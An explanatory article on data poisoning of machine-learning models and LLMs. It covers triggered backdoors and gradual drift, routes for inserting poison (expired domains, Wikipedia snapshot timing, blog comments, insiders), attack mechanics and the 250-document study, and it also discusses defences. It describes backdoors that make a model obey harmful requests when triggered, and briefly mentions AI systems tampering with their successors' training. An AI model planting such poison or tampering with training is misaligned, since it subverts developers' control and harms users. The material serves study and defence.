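# Data poisoning: triggered outcomes and gradual behavioural drift

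## What is data poisoning, and how does a triggered outcome differ from gradual drift?

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Such models, from spam filters to chatbots, learn most of their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so anyone who can change the examples can influence how the model behaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed. In 2017 Gu and colleagues poisoned image classifiers by adding a small patch to some of the training pictures and changing their labels, which taught the classifiers to misread any picture with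 the patch on it.

Some data poisoning attacks leave a model behaving normally until a chosen cue triggers a chosen action. Others shift the model's everyday behaviour without a cue, sometimes by a small step at each round of training.

### Where the training data comes in

A large language model is trained in several stages, each on a different kind of data. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would need 11 trillion tokens. People could not check that much text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant.

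*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers show the model requests together with ideal answers, using far fewer but much higher-quality examples than in pretraining. In *preference training*, people pick the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Poison can take a different form at each stage: a document in pretraining, a bad answer in fine-tuning, or just a dishonest choice between two answers in preference training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, which makes these smaller datasets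 more attractive to tamper with.

*Continual learning* means repeatedly updating a deployed model on new data. For example, a spam filter might retrain on last week's mail, and a malware detector on newly submitted files. Gradual attacks depend on continual learning, or at least on a series of model versions, because an attacker with only one attempt cannot shift a model's behaviour in small steps. NIST describes three real incidents, involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier. In all three, the attackers created the poisoned data after the model's release and relied on later updates.

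### One spam filter, attacked in two ways

Suppose a spam filter gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam), combines the scores of the words in a message, and retrains each week on the mail it has received. It counts any message it delivered as legitimate unless someone complained about it.

An attacker sends a batch of harmless notes that all contain an odd word nobody else uses. The filter delivers them, retrains, and learns to treat the word as a strong sign of legitimate mail. Months later the attacker puts the word into real spam, and the filter lets it through. It still handles mail without the word as it did before. The harmless notes are the *poison*, training examples that an attacker has inserted or altered. The odd word is the *trigger*, the cue in the input that switches on the planted behaviour. That behaviour, letting the spam through,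 is the *payload*. A *backdoor* is the learned link between trigger and payload, which leaves other behaviour unchanged.

Suppose a more patient attacker sends messages that are slightly more like advertising each week, but still mild enough to pass the filter. Each retraining makes the filter accept slightly more advertising-like mail as legitimate. After a year, it delivers plain advertising from anyone, not only the attacker. This is a *standing shift*, a change in the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs that needs no trigger. Poisoning that builds up such a shift over many updates or model versions is a *drift attack*.

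*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats the trigger as a function *T* that turns an input *x* into a triggered input *T*(*x*). Let *f* be the model that clean data would have produced and *g* the poisoned one. With a perfect backdoor, *g*(*x*) matches *f*(*x*) on ordinary inputs, while *g*(*T*(*x*)) contains the payload. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and *clean performance* is how well *g* does on inputs without the trigger. A standing shift has no *T*, and *g*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) on ordinary inputs, even if only in a few answers out of a hundred. A drift attack produces a chain of models *g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₙ, each close to the one before it, with the last far from the first.

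In laboratory tests, poisoning has damaged real spam filters both unconditionally and conditionally. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that sorts mail into legitimate, spam and unsure. Their "dictionary" attack aimed to make the filter useless. The filter learned from the attack emails as spam, and because they contained a huge vocabulary, it came to associate ordinary words with spam. Their "focused" attack aimed to block one particular future message, using emails that contained only words the attacker guessed would appear in it.

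In the main comparison, each training inbox held about 1,000 messages, with a *poison rate* (poison as a fraction of the training data) of 1% and a *poison count* (the number of poisoned examples) of roughly ten. A filter trained on clean mail recognised 97% of legitimate messages. The dictionary attack reduced this to 66% with words from an English dictionary, 47% with common words from Usenet discussion groups, and 4.6% with the strongest word list. In the focused attack, the filter recognised only 5.8% of the targets as legitimate even when the attacker guessed just half of the target's words, and it recognised none when the attacker guessed nine words in ten.

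Both attacks took effect quickly. The dictionary attack produced a lasting shift in behaviour in a single round of training, which suggests that lacking a trigger and being gradual are separate properties.

### Two questions, four cells

A poisoning effect may or may not depend on a cue, and in either case it can come from one training run or build up over many. The familiar contrast between a sudden backdoor and a slow drift conflates these two distinctions.

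| | From one training run | Built up over many updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Only when a cue is present** | *Triggered attack, planted at once.* A patch on a picture makes an image classifier misread it. | *Triggered attack, planted or kept alive over time.* Compromised participants in shared training keep sending in the same backdoor. |
| **On ordinary inputs** | *Standing shift, planted at once.* The dictionary attack makes SpamBayes distrust ordinary mail. | *Drift attack.* Organised users reward slanted answers, and successive versions of an assistant lean further. |

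A *triggered attack* (the top row) is poisoning whose effect appears only when a trigger or one chosen input is present. The focused attack on SpamBayes is one, even though nobody adds anything to the target message, because the message itself is the trigger. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger" because the function *T* leaves the input unchanged.

The top right cell, which people tend to forget, has an example from federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and send model updates to a server that combines them. NIST reports that most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised clients do not regularly take part, though they last longer in parameters that the rest of the training seldom uses. NIST classifies this as *model poisoning*, where the attacker changes the model rather than the data, because clients send updates and not examples. In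 data poisoning too, an attacker may need many rounds to plant or maintain a behaviour that depends entirely on a cue.

The drift example comes from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties. Attackers with ordinary user accounts could coax an assistant into slanted answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model could gradually become more slanted without anyone breaking into the company. Banerjee and Aarne present this as a possibility and report no experiment, so the example doesn't show how far such an attack would get.

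The distinction between the rows blurs when the cue is broad. Fendley and colleagues note that an attacker can select examples by concept as well as by word, for instance everything that discusses political issues. Whether a model that slants all its political answers has a backdoor or a shift in behaviour depends on how much of ordinary use involves politics. A tester who asks a general-purpose chatbot a few hundred varied questions will eventually raise politics, but will almost certainly never type a random string of letters that serves as a cue. It makes sense to speak of a trigger when everyday use and testing would mostly miss the cue, and of a standing shift when they would run into it, though some cases fall in between.

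### How this fits the established classifications

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three axes. *Causative* attacks, which include all data poisoning, change the training data, whereas *exploratory* attacks exploit a finished model. *Integrity* attacks let harmful things through, whereas *availability* attacks block harmless ones. An attack may also be *targeted* at a particular input or *indiscriminate* across a wide class of them. This last axis, which they describe as a spectrum, is the closest to the rows of the table. The match is not exact, because a backdoor that works on any message containing the trigger covers a great many inputs and is still conditional.

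NIST divides poisoning into four categories: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any input that contains the trigger. NIST notes that, among the attacks in the literature on predictive models, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs to the model in use, because someone has to insert the trigger. A standing shift requires nothing more from the attacker after training. But one important kind of standing shift fits none of the four categories well. A chatbot that has come to favour one company's products may be as capable as ever, and its bias isn't limited to a few chosen inputs or tied to a trigger.

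Banerjee and Aarne cover both standing shifts and triggered attacks. They separate *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes systematic ideological bias, which is a standing shift; basic backdoors, which are triggered attacks; and secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. Sabotage will usually be a standing shift too, of the crude sort the dictionary attack produced.

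None of these schemes makes the number of updates its own category, although they do consider retraining. Barreno and colleagues include periodic retraining in their spam examples, and *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, specifically classifies attacks on online learning algorithms. These schemes treat time as part of the setting, but it deserves more prominence for a defender because it determines how many chances there are to notice the poisoning.

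The literature strongly agrees that poisoning is harder to detect when its effect depends on a cue. Banerjee and Aarne rank ideological bias as the least worrying form of subversion because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics, while a backdoor can stay inactive through the same tests. NIST likewise observes that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures and that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

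Barreno and colleagues tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter noticeably worse on a set of known mail. It discarded every dictionary email, but caught only 7% of the focused emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Barreno and colleagues suggest that this is because a focused attack affects one future message, and the known mail may contain nothing like it.

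That evidence concerns damage large enough to show up in a single comparison. A bias of a few per cent is harder to detect, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that even a large one is open to dispute where people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. If the bias grows slowly, it is also unclear what to compare the model with, since last month's version may already have shifted.

### Neighbouring attacks, and drift that nobody intends

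Several other attacks produce similar symptoms without changing the model's parameters. In *prompt injection*, an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The injected text directly affects the model only while it is part of the model's input.

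*Memory poisoning* lasts longer because many agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) keep notes from one session to the next. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that an attacker needs to plant a note only once, because the agent later retrieves it and treats it as trusted knowledge. In their tests on two agent systems, the attacks succeeded about half the time on average. They also describe a process that looks much like drift. Some agents turn finished tasks into reusable procedures and refine them with use. Every run without an error counts as confirmation, so a planted step can become more firmly embedded each time.

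Companies have already tried to bias assistants in this way. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that were meant to make an assistant remember a business as a trusted source or something similar. The companies had hidden them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time. A successful prompt would produce a steady preference with no visible cause, much as a standing shift does, but only in that user's assistant. The user can also delete the memory, whereas a poisoned model contains no separate entry to delete.

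*Retrieval poisoning* targets the documents that a system looks up before it answers. NIST describes research in which a single planted document was enough to steer the output. The effect can be limited to questions that retrieve the document, and removing the document ends it. But if a developer later trains a model on the planted documents, or on conversations they influenced, that material can poison the model itself. The effect may then spread to other questions and persist after the documents are removed.

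Models and data also drift without any attacker. Prices change, slang changes and sensors age, so a model trained on last year's data gets worse at handling this year's. The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other bodies treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Barreno and colleagues explain that many learning methods assume training data and later inputs come from the same distribution, and that both natural change and an attacker can break this assumption. The difference is intent, which can't be determined from an accuracy figure.

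Retraining, the usual remedy for natural drift, can help an attacker. NIST gives the example of detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain them on recent readings because a plant's normal signals change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a real attack later passes as normal operation. An operator who stopped retraining would prevent this attack, but the detector would fit the plant less and less well.

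## How does an attacker get poisoned data into a training set?

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already edit the training data, and examines what damage follows or how to prevent it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that hundreds of papers make this assumption, and asked how the attacker would get the data in. The answer depends on who the attacker is. A blog commenter and someone who prepares a company's fine-tuning data could both poison a language model, but only the second can be fairly sure that the poisoned data will reach the training set.

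### Who can change what

| Attacker | What they can change | For how long | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public who posts on the web | Comments, wiki edits, their own pages | Until a moderator steps in, but any copy already taken remains | Triggered attack |
| Buyer of an expired domain | Whatever a dataset's users download from that address | As long as they pay for the domain | Triggered attack |
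| User who rates answers | The feedback on answers the model gave them | As long as the developer trains on ratings | Drift attack |
| Data supplier | Examples and labels in its own deliveries | As long as the contract runs | Either |
| Insider at the developer | Post-training data, and perhaps the filters | Until someone notices | Either |
| State with hacking ability | What an insider can, plus the public routes on a large scale | Until someone notices | Either |

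The last column mostly follows from the one before it. A triggered attack can succeed with a single delivery if the trigger and payload appear together in the same examples. A drift attack requires the attacker to keep supplying data and the developer to keep training on the same source. Web posts are poorly suited to drift because the attacker cannot tell which posts the developer collected until the next model comes out. An attacker who rates answers can try again in each round of feedback, though each rating has little effect.

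Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public data from outside as "spray and pray". An insider, by contrast, can read the filtering code and write poison that passes it. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less carefully than web text because the companies expect attacks to come from the web. Among insiders, junior engineers handle the data directly and attract little attention, while executives can often override security controls.

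Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and states can recruit insiders as well as break in. They also list terrorist groups, which they expect to manage only crude poisoning of public data, and AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. They leave out criminals because the work is hard and the profit small. That seems right for a hidden backdoor in a leading model, but it is less convincing for simple attempts to promote a product, since Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

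### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the pictures from those addresses. One example is LAION-400M, a 2021 list of about 400 million captioned images. Maintainers publish lists instead of pictures to avoid storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. The pictures a developer downloads may therefore differ from the ones the maintainer saw, and Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference *split-view poisoning*.

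If a dataset is distributed as a list of image addresses and captions, an attacker can poison it by registering expired domains. Owners only rent domain names, so when one stops paying, anyone can register the domain and serve different pictures from the old addresses. The attacker cannot alter the captions, but does not need to know when the next developer will download the listed pictures.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces. Older datasets relied on more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images on the day it was released in 2022, because some domains had expired during the nearly one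 year it took to compile.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted a model to misread, they found 1,000 entries whose captions already contained the wrong label they wanted, and replaced those entries' images with the picture. This changed 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model gave the wrong label for 60% of the chosen pictures. A similar attempt to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures worked for 90% of them. Both are triggered attacks, with the chosen picture as the trigger.

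Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements, and they saw no evidence of an attack.

A simple defence, in principle, is for the maintainer to publish a *cryptographic hash* of each picture, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so the developer can discard every download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and a widely used download tool gained an option to check them.

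Checking images against their original hashes also rejects harmless ones, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would have discarded two thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional for this reason. A looser *perceptual hash* tolerates resizing, but an attacker can craft a different picture that still matches. Even a strict match shows only that the picture hasn't changed since the maintainers hashed it, so the check can't catch poison that was there from the start.

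The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first published their findings.

### Editing a wiki just before its snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. An attacker's edit can still reach a training set because developers generally train on snapshots, the copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at intervals, rather than on the live site. A bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it even after editors revert the page. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning poisoning*.

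In 2022, snapshots of English Wikipedia began on fixed days twice a month, took nearly a day and copied the articles in a regular order. Carlini and colleagues could use earlier snapshots to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They also measured how quickly editors reverted changes over 18 months, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller wikis tended to be more exposed because their copying times were easier to predict.

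Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. But a triggered attack might need only a few articles.

They proposed two remedies. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from a briefly visible edit. Or it could delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In their data, editors caught half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The second remedy requires only a short delay, but it depends somewhat on trusted editors. Neither remedy does much to protect obscure articles that few people watch, or to stop a patient attacker, whose edits would look valid to a human reader and accumulate slowly.

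Some of this has changed. Snapshots became monthly in January 2026 and the Wikimedia Foundation began publishing files from a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. The new system draws on a stored table of edits that a regular job checks against the live database. The monthly schedule halves the number of openings an attacker has each year, but the timing weakness may remain. The old system still produces its file of current articles, and neither document discusses whether outsiders can predict when an article will be copied.

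Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity also have another source as partners of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, so the 2022 timings may not apply to the data they receive. The service now attaches scores for missing citations and unreliable references, which might expose a crude insertion.

English Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller share of language models' training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 model. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). Most of the other documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

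### Posting comments: the HalfLife estimate

An attacker does not own the pages in Common Crawl but can write on some of them, for instance in the comments under a blog post. Graf and colleagues developed an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

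Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 web crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they then replaced real comments with poisoned ones, which were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The software that strips a web page down to its main text left 71.9% of the planted comments in place.

The third probability comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3. Simple rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores quality passed 47.1% of what was left. Together these make about 5.5%. The full estimate is therefore

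0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of pages.

To land *n* documents in the corpus, an attacker has to try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the probability that an attempt on one page succeeds. Graf and colleagues set *n* at 250, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a backdoor. If *p* is 0.0013, the attacker has to try roughly 190,000 pages.

Most of those attempts would fail at once, because an "attempt" here includes every page the attacker looks at, and about 97 in 100 have no comments. The attacker would post a comment on only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages. But the 3.4% includes pages that display comments without letting strangers add them. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the other probabilities stayed the same, the attacker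 would have to search about 820,000 pages, but would still post only about 6,300 comments. Automated posting could handle either total.

Nobody has tried this on the live web. Graf and colleagues posted comments only to test sites on their own machines, to avoid harming real sites. Their estimate doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code. It also uses only one set of filters, and major AI companies' crawlers and filters may behave differently.

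The target of 250 may also be too low. Banerjee and Aarne report that the documents in that experiment averaged 1,150 tokens, many times the length of these comments, so placing 250 short comments on 250 pages may not have the same effect.

Writing better comments didn't seem to help the attacker much. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for poisoned pages. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends largely on the rest of the page.

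Anyone can also pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, so 92.9% of the slots were still empty placeholders, to be filled later in a reader's browser. Loading 10,000 of the pages in a real browser filled most of the slots, but usually with a separate embedded page whose contents text extraction could not reach. The 5.6% of slots with readable text contained only automatic topic suggestions from Google and stray bits of code, none of it written by advertisers.

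Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it, to improve its quality. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, a nonsense trigger word survived in only 6.7% of cases and strings of random characters in 1.2%, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is therefore a much better defence against triggers made of odd strings than against slanted opinions, which can shift a model's behaviour without a trigger.

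### Keeping comments out

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but do not test them. A developer could strip comments from every page or filter them separately. That would block poison placed in comments, but it would also remove much genuine discussion, including useful answers on help forums. It would not catch poison in the main text of a page that the attacker owns.

A developer could instead give less weight to any page with an open comment form. This is easier than separating comments from articles, but it also gives less weight to good articles that allow comments.

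Comparing successive crawls would show where new comments had appeared. However, the developer has to keep the older copies, and the comparison will flag every lively discussion and miss any poison that was already there at the first crawl.

Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone posts and moderate repetitive comments. WordPress, the most common publishing software, runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could close many comment forms at once. These measures would inconvenience the sites and their readers but mainly benefit AI developers.

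Carlini and colleagues raise the idea of trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. This would hinder an attacker who controls a few domains. But it could backfire against mass commenting, because the attacker already repeats the same message across thousands of sites.

### Filters and records inside the company

A developer can try to filter out poisoned data from any source before training. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate how accurate the filter would have to be with a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data.

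How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. Someone relying on comments would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000, which is a serious obstacle. An insider who can add files to the dataset could easily supply 250,000 documents, or add 250 after the filter has run. The example also assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it discarded 1% of it, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

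Provenance records are a more direct defence against the insider. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source address and collection time for web text, and the name of the model for model-written text. They also recommend storing the data on media that nobody can overwrite, requiring more than one person to approve a change, logging every filter and edit, and recomputing the hashes at intervals. Planting known bad examples can reveal whether someone has weakened the filters.

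Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that these measures slow down the people who build the models. Dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams makes the filters harder to evade, but it can also make them worse, and it leaves a few people with unusual power over the data.

Suppliers need to keep their own records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *AI Data Security* in 2025 as joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance recommends provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for outside datasets. It also recommends that suppliers verify the integrity of what they deliver. A signature shows who sent a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it offers no protection if the supplier, or someone on its staff, poisoned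 the data. Banerjee and Aarne think more research is needed on how a supplier could prove that its data is sound.

Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of exactly what each maintainer of a public dataset distributes. The log would expose a hacked or dishonest maintainer who gave different developers different versions, but an attacker could still poison a version that everyone receives.

Even with a complete record, poison that looks harmless is hard to recognise. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers an attacker with access to a half-trained model, who might use it to create innocent-looking examples that push that particular model towards a hidden goal. The record would show when the examples entered the dataset but not what they would do, so the note suggests tracing and vetting the origin of data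 made during training before adding it.

The note's preferred arrangement, "Plan A", combines tamper-proof tracking of all training data with audits of the finished model and controls that stop anyone from replacing a deployed model with another. "Plan B" omits the tracking. "Plan C" keeps only the audits, and the note's author suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were in this position. An insider at such a company might not need to poison the data, since training a disloyal model separately and swapping it in could be easier.

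## How does poisoned data tie an action to a trigger, and how much does it take?

Once the poisoned data is in the training set, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the training data. If some of that data pairs a trigger with a payload, training can reduce the loss by teaching the model that pairing along with the rest of the data.

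### The backdoor objective

Suppose a training set contains *n* clean examples, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*, and *m* poisoned examples, each with a triggered input *T*(*x*) and the payload *p* as its output. Write ℓ for the loss on a single example and *g* for the model. Training then tries to minimise

Σ ℓ(*g*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + Σ ℓ(*g*(*T*(*x*ⱼ)), *p*)

where the sum on the left runs over the *n* clean examples and the sum on the right over the *m* poisoned ones. The clean sum is small if the model handles ordinary inputs well. The poisoned sum is small if the model produces the payload whenever the trigger is present. Because the two sums concern different inputs, a model with enough capacity can make both small.

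A backdoor can leave clean test scores unchanged. In the spam filter example, the odd word never appears in clean mail, so training can fit the poisoned notes by changing only that word's score. A neural network has no parameter reserved for the trigger, so learning a backdoor could also affect how it handles clean inputs, but a large network usually has enough spare capacity that the effect is hard to measure.

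The clean examples also help the attacker, because they teach the model not to produce the payload when the trigger is absent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The payload was an extra, hidden command. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor produced the payload on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

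In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained the poisoned image classifiers mentioned earlier, which they called *BadNets*. In their scenario, a customer hires an outside company to train a model, and that company is the attacker. One of their classifiers read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. Later that year, Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and could only add a few pictures. About 50 poisoned pictures were enough for an attack success rate above 90% against face recognition, with a pair of glasses as one of the triggers.

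### Making a model wrong about one chosen input

A backdoor is useful only if the trigger appears in the model's input. An attacker who cares about a single known input doesn't need a trigger and can instead make the model err on that input alone. The crude way is to add the input to the training set with the wrong label, much as Carlini and colleagues did when they paired chosen pictures with false captions. Anyone who checks the labels can spot this, so *clean-label* poisoning uses only poisoned examples with correct labels.

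*Poison Frogs!*, a 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, introduced a method for images. Say the attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog. The attacker starts with a real photograph of a dog, *b*, and searches for a slightly altered version, *q*, that minimises

‖φ(*q*) − φ(*t*)‖² + β‖*q* − *b*‖²

Here *t* is the fish photograph, and φ is the network's internal description of a picture, a long list of numbers that its last layer uses to assign a label. The left term brings the altered picture's description closer to the fish's. The right term keeps the picture looking like the original dog, so a person correctly labels it a dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. When the network learns to label this picture a dog, it tends to label the fish a dog too, because their descriptions are almost the same.

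One poisoned picture could be enough if the developer reused an existing network and retrained only its last layer. Training the whole network changes φ, so the descriptions of the poisoned picture and the target can become less similar. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned pictures when the whole network was trained, each with a faint overlay of the target.

In *Witches' Brew*, first released in 2020, Geiping and colleagues instead matched gradients, which give the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. They altered correctly labelled pictures so that training on them would move the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label. This was the first attack of its kind to work on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, which has more than a million pictures.

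This kind of attack is the purest case of a one-time outcome. A test set will almost certainly not contain the chosen input, the labels are correct, and nobody has to add anything to the finished system's input. But the attacker has to know the chosen input in advance, and the attack causes only that one error.

### The 250-document study

Most research on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models look harder to attack because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other bodies, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier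 research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Each poisoned document began with a short stretch of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the tokens in a text, so random tokens score much higher than predictable prose. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

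With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. Souly and colleagues report that the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne assume a lower average of 1,150 tokens.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
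| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poison rate | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Equivalent to | 1 token in 29,000 | 1 token in 619,000 |

The largest model's poison rate was about 1/22 of the smallest model's, yet the attack worked about as well on both. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

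Souly and colleagues also tried a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, because gibberish is a breakdown of the model's output rather than a new behaviour. They tested this at only one model size, using Pythia 6.9B, an open model published with copies saved during its training. They resumed its training from the halfway point with different amounts of poison, at rates from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned examples, success was similar at every rate. The poisoned model seldom switched language without the trigger, and it scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

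The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. On the curve they fitted to these results, the hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about five, but they caution that many other curves would fit equally well.

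### Does only the count matter?

Souly and colleagues point to two opposing effects as models grow. A larger model is trained on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. In their tests, the backdoor was about as strong in smaller models trained on half the usual data as in those trained on double. If the two effects merely cancelled out, the backdoor should have been weaker with more clean data, since the models were no larger. Clean data therefore seems to dilute a backdoor very little, at least over that fourfold range.

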